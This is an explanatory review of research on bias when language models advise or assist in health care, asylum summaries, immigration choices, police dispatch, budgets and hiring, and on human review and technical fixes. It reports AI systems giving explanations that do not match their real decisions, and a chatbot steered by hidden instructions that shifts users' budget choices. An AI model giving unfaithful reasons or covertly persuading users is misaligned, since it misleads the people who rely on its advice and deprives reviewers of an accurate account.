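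The models mostly ranked the services as the doctors had, but differed when a visit left only five minutes for prevention. The doctors gave advice on diet, exercise or weight a high priority in 38% of cases, and the models in 8.8%. A clinic that followed the models would give even less of this advice, which can add years to a patient's life. This could disadvantage groups in which obesity is more common.

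However, the study does not test for racial or gender bias. One patient was a White woman with diabetes and the other was a Black man without it, so any difference in advice could have a medical reason.

The same experiment also tests simulated survey respondents, which a health agency might use to avoid paying for a real survey. The doctors simulated by the models agreed with one another far more than the real doctors did. For the first patient's short visit, the standard deviation (the typical spread) of answers on the five-point scale was 0.55 for the simulated doctors and 1.39 for the real ones.

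When at least three quarters of the doctors agreed on whether to prioritise a service, the models matched them 94% of the time. When the doctors were divided, the models gave the service a high priority only 21% of the time. An agency that relied on simulated respondents could therefore overlook a view that many people hold. The experiment simulated doctors rather than the public, so it cannot show whether models would miss the views of particular ethnic or income groups.

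### Which child is at greater risk of obesity?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. The children differed in one characteristic, such as race or family income, and the team told the chatbots that everything else was equal. The team asked about six topics, including diet, sleep and family history, and repeated each question three times. They collected 1,638 answers, including those to the general questions described below.

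When both children had the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, the chatbots rated the child from the low-income family at higher risk in 40 of 42 comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 rated a Black child at higher risk than a White child on all six topics, and four other models did so on four or five. Only ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, rated the Black and White children equal on every topic.

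These answers partly reflect real statistics, since obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States. But much of that difference comes from living conditions, such as what food a family can afford. If everything else really is equal, race does little to predict a child's risk. A parent or doctor who trusts the answer might see obesity as a racial trait and overlook causes they could change. The question also encourages the model to pick one child, so a chatbot may make such comparisons less often in ordinary conversation.

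The team also asked about a child without giving any demographic details. None of the 126 answers contained openly stigmatising language. However, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM never adapted their advice on food and lifestyle to non-Western cultures, while Claude did so in 72% of its answers. A health department that used such answers to draft a campaign could produce leaflets that many families would find hard to follow. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues tested answers to individual questions, not campaign material.

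### Health advice in other languages

Wang and colleagues used only English prompts, even for the three Chinese models, so their results do not show what a parent would learn by asking in Spanish or Mandarin. Similarly, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, most evaluations of scribes cover English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations, although patients and doctors in countries such as Singapore routinely switch between languages mid-sentence.

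Rabotin and colleagues' study is a start, but it covers one pair of languages and tests notes rather than advice. To find out whether advice is equally good in every language, researchers would need to ask the same health questions in each language and have clinicians who speak it check the answers. They would also need to have people translate the questions carefully, because a clumsy translation could make a model seem worse in a language than it is.

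## What happens when public authorities use generative AI?

Public authorities have begun to use generative AI for work that takes up much of their staff's time, such as reading interview transcripts, searching policy documents and answering questions from the public. In the best-documented cases, an official still makes the decision. Most experiments give the model a larger role, such as choosing between immigrants, ranking emergency calls or dividing a budget. They show what a model might do in that role, but not how claimants fare today.

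### Why public decisions are different

A job applicant rejected by one employer can try another, but an asylum seeker in Britain has to deal with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and can only challenge its refusal on appeal. In the hiring simulations, many applicants were rejected by every employer because the employers shared a model. An authority that uses one tool for all claims of a certain kind creates the same situation by design. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), written for the Council of Europe, warns that the speed and scale of automated systems can spread discrimination through a whole system.

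Authorities also usually have to give people reasons for their decisions, which helps those people find mistakes. Betty de G.'s *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026) describes how Britain refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child because of an official note that supposedly called their return safe. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. The judge could check the note because the refusal relied on it, whether a person or a program had invented it. A mistake in an internal summary that the claimant never sees is much harder to discover.

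### From answering questions to deciding

The closer a tool is to the decision, the more directly its bias can affect someone.

| Task | Example | Usual technology |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the public | Chatbots and virtual assistants | Fixed scripts or generative AI |
| Preparing a file | Summaries of asylum interviews in Britain | Generative AI |
| Recommending | Choosing which French benefit recipients to check for fraud | Predictive model |
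| Deciding | Decisions issued without human input | Mostly fixed rules |

Most documented discrimination in benefits and employment services comes from predictive systems. Xenidis describes an Austrian prototype that put single mothers and people with a migration background at a disadvantage when it estimated jobseekers' prospects. In France, campaigners have taken the family benefits agency to the highest administrative court over its fraud model, alleging discrimination by sex, family status, age and disability. These systems show how much harm a biased public tool can do, but they are poor evidence about language models because, like the Dutch childcare benefits model, they calculate scores rather than generate text.

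Xenidis also lists tax, transport, migration and policing among the areas where authorities use or test automated systems, but stresses that nobody has a reliable overview. When French campaigners asked how the fraud model worked, the agency released code for earlier versions and a partly blacked-out list of variables.

Xenidis considers chatbots probably less harmful than fraud detection, which seems right when someone asks about opening hours. But if a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, they may never apply, and then they have no refusal to appeal. The models that Kearney and colleagues tested told women less often than men that they were eligible.

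A government chatbot may also treat people differently depending on the language they use. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) had models rate the same universities and cities in several languages and found nationality bias in their recommendations. There seems to be little published evidence on whether government chatbots answer equally well in every language residents speak.

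### Two AI tools in the British asylum system

The Home Office uses two generative AI tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary for the official who decides the claim. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the ministry's information about conditions in other countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools. All decision-makers gained access to the search tool in July 2025 and to the summary tool in April 2026.

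Johari (2026) points out that the summary tool writes a new account rather than retrieving the claimant's own, and doesn't mark where it departs from the transcript. Asylum claims often depend on whether an official finds the person credible, and if a summary leaves out why someone gave two different dates, the account can look like a lie. Interpreting errors could also carry over into the summary, as they did with medical scribes, and would affect only people who need an interpreter.

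The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small trials held between May and December 2024. Officials with a summary tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on a transcript than a comparison group, and those with a search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results with and without the tools.

The last finding is less reassuring than it sounds because specialists read every summary before officials could use it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore tested decisions made with checked summaries, while in normal use nobody checks most summaries first. Even so, 23% of the users surveyed were not fully confident in the summaries, though this was only about six of the 26 respondents.

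The trial could also have missed serious discrimination. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that it had too few cases to test every characteristic. Officials logged 334 cases with the summary tool and 95 without it. Suppose that half of all claims succeed and that one nationality accounts for a tenth of them. The comparison for that nationality would then involve about 33 cases with the tool and 10 without, with a margin of error of about 36 percentage points. The tool could have reduced that group's success rate from 50% to 30% without producing a significant result.

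### What happened after the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from everyday use. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that failed or that a specialist flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If the sample was random, the true failure rate at the first check was probably between 17% and 28%.

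This figure may not be comparable with the 9% in the trial, although Open Rights Group treats it as an increase. In the trial, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or lacked information. After the rollout, a summary failed if it was not useful for getting an overview of the case or scored 2 or lower for factual consistency. Specialists also scored whether it contained the most important facts, but a low score for this could not make it fail. The new standard may therefore be stricter about usefulness but more lenient about omissions. This leniency is a problem for detecting bias, because Gemma's care summaries disadvantaged women mainly through omissions.

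Illingworth estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in those four months, so the specialists checked only roughly three in a thousand summaries. Officials can report a bad summary by email, but they sent only seven reports in that time. Claimants could spot some errors, but the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI on their claims, and they cannot see or correct the summaries. The reported figures combine all claimants, so they cannot show whether summaries fail more often for some nationalities or languages.

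The Home Office replies that the tools make no decisions. A minister told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). The official inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector had already found that one tool varied in effectiveness and reliability.

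### Would ChatGPT admit you?

A model that chose between applicants would have much more power than one that summarises their files. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from late 2023 and April 2024 make such choices. Each model played a US immigration officer and made 10,000 choices, each between two invented applicants. The applicants varied at random in nine respects, including sex, education, English, occupation and country of origin. Mao and Zhao compared the models' choices with those people had made in an earlier experiment by Hainmueller and Hopkins, which used the same task.

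From the choices, Mao and Zhao estimated a coefficient b for each characteristic. If two applicants differ only in that characteristic, the chance of choosing the one who has it is:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

A coefficient of 0 gives 50%. The table shows how often each decision-maker would choose an applicant from the named country over an otherwise identical applicant from India, calculated from the published coefficients with this formula. A dagger marks figures that do not differ significantly from 50%.

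| Country | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| France | 52% † | 57% | 48% † |
| Poland | 53% † | 58% | 58% |
| Mexico | 51% † | 47% † | 44% |
| Sudan | 42% | 48% † | 58% |
| Iraq | 35% | 48% † | 59% |

GPT-3.5 favoured the three European countries. GPT-4 also favoured Germany and Poland, but it favoured Iraq most, whereas people had rejected Iraqi applicants most often. Mao and Zhao nevertheless conclude that the models are biased towards privileged nationalities. They rely mainly on interviews in which the models' answers praised Germany and France and suggested extra security checks for people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia. But a model's explanation is generated text and may not describe how the model makes its choices. GPT-4's statements about Iraqis were more negative than its choices, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues found for speakers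 of African American English.

Fluency in English had a much larger effect than nationality. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would choose a fluent speaker over an otherwise identical applicant with an interpreter 88% of the time, while people would do so 70% of the time. An immigration authority might have a legitimate reason to consider English for a work visa, but it would have little reason to do so for a claim of persecution. A model that favors fluent speakers could put people from many countries at a disadvantage even if it ignored nationality.

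The experiment does not closely resemble immigration work, because officers normally apply legal criteria to one person at a time instead of choosing the better of two. The models are also outdated. However, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a Western-centred bias across models in a broader audit, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared. Post-training reduced the bias but did not change its direction.

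### Eleven models answer emergency calls

Police dispatchers must judge within moments how urgent a call is, and a wrong judgement can send armed officers to someone who has done nothing. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* that US call centres already use AI to help sort non-emergency calls. The researchers tested how 11 general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, would handle emergency calls.

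Researchers wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts in English and Mandarin. In five pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In another five, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. In the last five, the two versions differed in the sex of the caller, victim or suspect. The models rated each version 30 times on a scale from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response), producing 19,800 ratings in total.

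In the six pairs that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the cue changed the ratings by an average of only 0.015 levels, ignoring direction. In the other nine pairs, where the right priority was less clear, the average difference was 0.207 levels. The triage studies suggested the same pattern for patients. The next table gives the average differences for all calls.

| Cue | English | Mandarin |
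|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Sex | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |

An English-only audit would have found about half the difference by sex that appeared in Mandarin. However, the translator also moved the scenes to Chinese streets and institutions, so language may not be the only cause.

Religious appearance had the largest effect, but its direction depended on the scenario. When a man left a backpack at a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the call's priority by an average of 0.385 levels in English. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument for half an hour, the same signs lowered the priority by an average of 0.233 levels. A few models caused most of that drop. Claude lowered its rating by 1.67 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin, perhaps because post-training had taught it not to treat Muslims as suspicious. Such a correction could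 protect an innocent man but could also delay the response to a real threat.

These extreme cases also affect the ranking of the three cues. Just three of 110 results, two from Claude and one from DeepSeek, make up about a quarter of the total difference for religious appearance. With other scenes or models, another cue might have come first.

The design also has a weakness for religion and race, because only one of the two versions included an extra description, and any added detail might have changed the rating. For example, when a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.22 levels in English. To show that race caused this, the researchers would also have needed a version with a White man. The tests of sex avoid this problem because both versions name a sex. In those tests, the models gave a woman who was being followed higher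 priority than a man, which could reflect a stereotype, a real difference in risk, or both.

Some of the reported statistical significance is also exaggerated, because the tests treated the 30 repetitions as independent results. The models ran at a temperature of zero, and the repetitions used only ten different combinations of opening and closing phrases, so many were close to copies. The audit is still good evidence that a detail about a suspect can change a model's response to an ambiguous call. A police authority would need many more scenes to estimate how often this happens.

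### How would models divide a social budget?

Governments also decide how much to spend on each group, and may ask a model for suggestions. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. Each model did this six times per country.

On average, the models gave pensions and older people about 15% of the Spanish budget and 14% of the German one, compared with 40–45% in typical European budgets. They gave housing almost 9% instead of about 2%, and employment about 11% instead of 5.5%. The researchers suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing attracts more attention than pensions.

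However, the comparison exaggerates the gap for pensions. The models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which the European figures barely include. Among pensions, health, family, employment and housing alone, pensions receive about 26% of the models' spending and about 49% in the European figures. This narrows the gap for pensions from a factor of nearly three to about two, but widens the gap for housing. The prompt for Spain also mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment, so a model that spent more on these problems was partly following its instructions.

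A different budget is not necessarily discriminatory, either, because a government might have good reasons to move money from pensions to housing. However, it usually cannot cut pensions that people have a legal right to. The study shows that a model's proposal contains political priorities that an official may not have asked for. These priorities can influence the people who use the model. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people who talked to a politically biased model moved their budget choices towards its position.

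The choice of model also mattered. Claude allocated 25.6% of the Spanish budget to pensions, while GPT-4o allocated 7.9%. Two ministries with different suppliers could therefore receive very different advice about the same problem. FairFund-Bench, in which models divided money between individuals, is closer to a decision about who receives help, but its appeals were for charity, not for benefits people are entitled to.

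### Do the tools make decisions faster and more consistent?

Authorities have good reason to try AI tools in asylum cases, since long waits harm asylum seekers and human decisions are inconsistent. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website for legal scholarship, notes that several researchers have compared asylum systems to roulette because outcomes depend so much on chance and bias. It argues that AI support might reduce this arbitrariness but could also repeat old biases or add new ones.

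The evidence on speed is mixed. The tool saved 23 minutes of transcript reading in the trial, and Illingworth argues that it can save this time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because a good overview can help someone read the full text faster. Still, the ministry can hardly count on saving all 23 minutes if every official reads as carefully as before.

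The trial also did not show that claimants get decisions sooner. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the monthly number of first decisions has been about 42% lower since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision has risen by 29%. These figures do not support the claim that the tool has sped up decisions, but they also do not show that it slowed them down, since staffing, policy or the mix of cases may have changed.

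There is even less evidence on consistency. To measure it, the Home Office would have to give the same file to several officials, some with a summary and some without, and compare how often the officials in each group disagree. Its trial compared different cases. A shared summary might make officials' decisions more consistent, but if it omits a crucial fact, several officials could make the same wrong decision.

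Models are not always consistent. Given the same prompt, DeepSeek allocated anywhere from 7% to 24% of the Spanish budget to health. Consistent decisions can also be unfair. GPT-4 very reliably preferred fluent English speakers, which would make its decisions predictable but no fairer to a refugee who needs an interpreter.

The Home Office can now test for unequal outcomes much better than it could in 2024. If the tool handled about 70,000 cases in four months, a nationality with a tenth of the claims would have about 7,000. Comparing their outcomes with those of 7,000 earlier claims would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points instead of 36. The Home Office would have to account for changes in policy and in the countries people flee from. It has promised to publish new evaluations, in which results by nationality and language would be most useful.

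## Do human reviewers correct biased output?

Organisations that use AI in decisions about people often stress that a person makes the final decision. The Home Office says this about its asylum tools, and EU law requires human oversight of many such systems. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

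Human review corrects bias only if reviewers notice it, have the time and authority to act on it, and are less biased than the model. Reviewers who see one case at a time struggle to notice a bias that shows only across hundreds of cases. A recruiter who opens only the top twenty CVs never sees the applicants whom the model wrongly ranked lower. Reviewers can also be more biased than the software. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which automated CV screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters.

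### Choosing from a biased shortlist

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested human review as a safeguard with 528 US adults recruited online rather than from personnel departments. For each vacancy, participants saw the CVs of five men and had four minutes to pick three for an interview. Two of the men were White, two belonged to one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and one was clearly unqualified. The four qualified men had about equally strong CVs. Anyone who left out the unqualified man had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

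Each participant filled four vacancies, the first without advice. For the other three, a simulated AI gave balanced, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The moderately biased recommendations matched the rates at which three real embedding models had favoured White candidates, or reversed those rates. When severely biased, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates.

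| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

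Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and reduced the severe bias by only 9 to 15 percentage points. They had shown no clear racial preference without advice, so being less biased than the model did not lead them to correct its bias.

However, the design made the advice easy to follow. The CVs were equally strong, so the recommendation was almost the only thing that separated the candidates, and participants gave up nothing by accepting it. People might resist more if the AI preferred someone plainly weaker. Each participant also saw only one moderately and one severely biased list, too few to reveal a pattern. On the other hand, the researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified man, so the figures cover the more careful reviews.

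Some participants took an implicit association test before they screened the CVs. These tests measure how quickly people link social groups with ideas such as high status, and some employers use them in bias training. Participants who took the test chose less stereotypically, with shifts of about 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The analysis also combined vacancies with and without AI advice, so it does not show that the test made anyone more resistant to a biased AI.

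Participants who called the AI's advice unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. Severe bias that matched racial stereotypes changed their choices by about 4 points on average, while severe bias that contradicted stereotypes changed them by about 49. They may have recognised only the more familiar, stereotypical bias. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the advice only after making their choices.

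### What professionals do

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

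Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" tool that used both and strongly favoured men. Both tools were predictive models, not language models. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women and Germans. The fair tool removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap, and the generic tool led to discrimination against women and Italians.

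Users of the generic tool followed it as closely as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This may be partly because participants were paid for good predictions and not for equal treatment. Many employers also reward good predictions rather than equal treatment.

However, even when either tool clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They had more grounds for choosing between applicants than Wilson's participants did, because the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score. But they did not choose more fairly as a result. German staff tended to prefer German applicants and Italian staff Italian ones, and they overrode the fair tool partly to suit such preferences.

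In interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation. Giving staff formal authority to disagree may therefore have little effect if they do not know when their employer wants them to use it.

Caseworkers sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had distorted some risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could check it against the call and the family's records, much as a doctor can check a triage rating against the patient. A slight bias is harder to spot than a faulty score, because each biased recommendation may look reasonable. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which presents the CV experiment,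 mentions similar findings on biased advice in medical diagnosis.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research finding that complex tasks and time pressure can increase this bias, while having to answer publicly for a decision can reduce it. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgement. In interviews for Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, front-line officials mostly described combining algorithmic tools with their own judgement. Some ignored the tools, and few deferred to them. Interviews may understate deference, since people do not always know how much a recommendation influenced them.

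Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It is a particular danger in human review because reviewers could discriminate even when the tool is unbiased. If officials accept a fraud warning about an immigrant but double-check the same warning about anyone else, the immigrant is worse off even though the tool treated everyone alike.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested both tendencies in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. They followed the prediction no more closely when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. When the researchers varied the teachers' ethnic background, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from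 an algorithm or a human expert.

A later study with Dutch civil servants did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier result could also have been a chance finding or one that does not apply to officials.

Other experiments provide little evidence of selective adherence. In the CV study, participants followed bias against White candidates for well-paid jobs as closely as bias in their favour. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with a tool as without one.

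### How a biased chatbot shifts a city budget

Advice can also come in a conversation, where the user can question it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide public money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants submitted a first budget to GPT-3.5, discussed it with the model in at least three exchanges and then submitted a final one. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

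Republicans and Democrats both moved towards the model's position, even when it contradicted their own. After talking to the liberal model, Republicans gave public safety 6.6 percentage points less of the budget and education 5.0 points more. Democrats who talked to the conservative model gave education 5.7 points less and veterans 5.5 points more. These four shifts were significant compared with the neutral model, but the same participants' shifts on welfare fell just short of significance. About half of all participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget.

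The instructions probably made the models more partisan than an ordinary chatbot, and the experiment concerned political bias, not discrimination. But moving money between schools, welfare and veterans affects some groups more than others. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán found that even a model without such instructions can favour some areas of spending, so an official who asks a model to comment on a draft budget could be influenced in the same way.

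Participants who recognised the model's bias moved as much as the others. Those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, although this is only a correlation. However, Wilson and colleagues cite a hiring study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

An explicit warning can also weaken a model's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which ChatGPT persuaded fewer participants after a short message told them it was biased against their party. But ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions about economic policy, so the warning made people more resistant to accurate information. A general warning can lead reviewers to distrust good advice as well as bad.

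### Why the model's reasons may not help

A reviewer could ask the model to justify each recommendation and reject those with poor reasons, but this would work only if the reasons were accurate. Roy and colleagues found that language models often gave justifications that did not match their hiring decisions. They checked whether the reasons fitted the CV and the rules, which is easier than checking whether the reasons describe how the model reached its decision.

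The researchers also had four models fill in a checklist of qualifications for each CV. All four reliably detected when the researchers had added a desirable qualification. When the researchers had removed required qualifications, MiniMax-M3 detected 26% of the gaps and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. A recruiter who trusted MiniMax-M3's checklist would often believe that an applicant had a qualification the CV did not mention.

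A yes-or-no decision alone can hide even more. After three required qualifications were removed from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax still shortlisted it every time. A recruiter who saw only "shortlist" would not know that anything was missing.

The model's stated reasons are even less useful for detecting bias against a name. Almost every CV has some weakness, and a model can cite it whether or not it affected the score. The recruiter would check the CV, find the weakness and agree with the score. Only a comparison with similar applicants would show that the model had overlooked the same weakness in someone else.

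Even informative explanations may not be enough to make reviewers correct biased output. In the experiment with professionals, the generic tool displayed a grade for each characteristic, so users could see that an applicant had gained points for being a man. They still followed it as closely as they followed the fair tool. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced excessive reliance on AI, but the benefit depended on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

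### Designing a better review

One promising change is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they can rely on an AI. One design required participants to give a first answer before the advice appeared. The designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. The task was about the nutrients in meals, so the result may not carry over to decisions about people.

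In the CV experiment, participants chose fairly evenly without advice, which suggests that recruiters would have a good starting point if they first decided independently. But they may change that decision after seeing the advice, as Fisher's participants did with the budgets they had submitted before talking to the model. An employer can still record the first decision and compare it with the final one to see whether the advice moves reviewers towards one group.

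Employers can also have someone review a random sample of rejected applications. This finds qualified people whom recruiters never see, provided that the reviewer does not know which applications the model rejected. Employers can hide this by mixing in some accepted applications. The sample has to be fairly large to reveal unequal treatment. Suppose that 10% of rejected applicants in one group and 20% in another were qualified. With 50 rejections from each group, the margin of error for this 10-point difference would be about 14 percentage points, so the employer could easily miss it. With 200 from each, the margin would be about 7 points.

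Reviewers' decisions need checking too, because an override can introduce bias as well as correct it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and feedback to decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. For example, an authority could compare how often each official overturns unfavourable recommendations for people of different nationalities. This would reveal selective adherence, which can't be seen in a single case.

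All of this takes time, and organisations often buy these tools to save time. A recruiter who reads every CV before seeing its score saves little reading time. An employer could limit the extra time by requiring independent first decisions only for borderline applicants, whose results are the least stable, and for a random sample of the rest.

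## Which technical measures reduce bias, and what do they cost?

Human reviewers miss much of a model's bias, so it makes sense to reduce the bias before anyone reads the output. Developers can change a model's training data, its post-training or its internal calculations. An organisation that uses a commercial model can usually change only what it sends to the model and what it does with the answers. Removing names works well when the name causes the bias, but it leaves other signs of identity in place. Instructions to be fair help with some models and backfire with others.

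### Balancing the training data

A developer can balance the training text, for example by adding a copy of each sentence with the male and female words exchanged. If 70% of the nurses in the original text are women, half of the nurses in the combined text will be. The method produces some nonsensical sentences, such as ones about men giving birth, and it is harder to use for race because writers rarely indicate race with a single word.

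A small remaining imbalance can grow when the system picks words. At a temperature of 0.2, a 52% probability of "she" for a nurse means that 60% of the generated nurses are women.

Removing suspect sources from the training data has less predictable effects, as Yahia and colleagues found when they removed Reddit. Hospitals and employers cannot afford to retrain a large model, so only developers can use these methods.

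### Training a model to prefer fair answers

In preference training, a developer shows the model two answers to the same request and adjusts the model so that the better answer becomes more likely than the other. To reduce bias, the developer marks the answer without the stereotype as better. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch, and anyone with the technical skills can do it with an open model.

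The main risk is that this training overshoots and reverses the bias. A common form of it keeps rewarding the model for widening the gap between the two answers, even after it has become neutral. This may be why the bias of Llama 3 8B reversed in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, and it could also have contributed to the reversal that Gao and colleagues found in OpenAI's models.

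A developer could instead train a model to give the same score to CVs that differ only in the name. Training can stop once the scores match, but it covers only the groups and cues that the developer thought to include. Evidence on post-training also suggests that preference training can remove a bias from a model's answers to direct questions while leaving it in place elsewhere. The developer therefore needs to test the model on decisions that were not part of the training.

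### Realistic details bring bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias prompts still work when a hiring task is more realistic. They used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to signal race and gender. They also gave each model one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

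With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap of the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

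When the researchers removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, the gaps stayed about the same, so those phrases do not appear to explain the direction of the gaps. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore cannot assume that an instruction that worked in a simple test will still work after someone edits the prompt.

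The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its explanations.

### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then tried to prevent the bias by intervening inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. For example, changing the person in a text from a man to a woman tends to shift the activations in a consistent way along the gender direction.

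To find the race direction, the researchers averaged the model's activations for short, invented cases about White people and for similar cases about Black people. They subtracted one average from the other, scaled each number by how much it usually varies, and set the length of the result to one. Call this direction u. The projection v·u measures how far along the direction an activation v lies. The target b is halfway between the projections of the two group averages. The edit then replaces every activation v with:

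v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the average projection is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so b is 2. For a CV with a projection of 2.8, the edit subtracts 0.8 along the race direction, and for one with a projection of 1.1, it adds 0.9. Both end up at 2, so the model can no longer tell them apart along this direction, while everything at right angles to it stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every token and every layer.

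A simpler method sets the projection to 0. In the example, 0 lies outside the range between the two groups, so the model would have to process values that rarely occur. This may be why the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers with this method.

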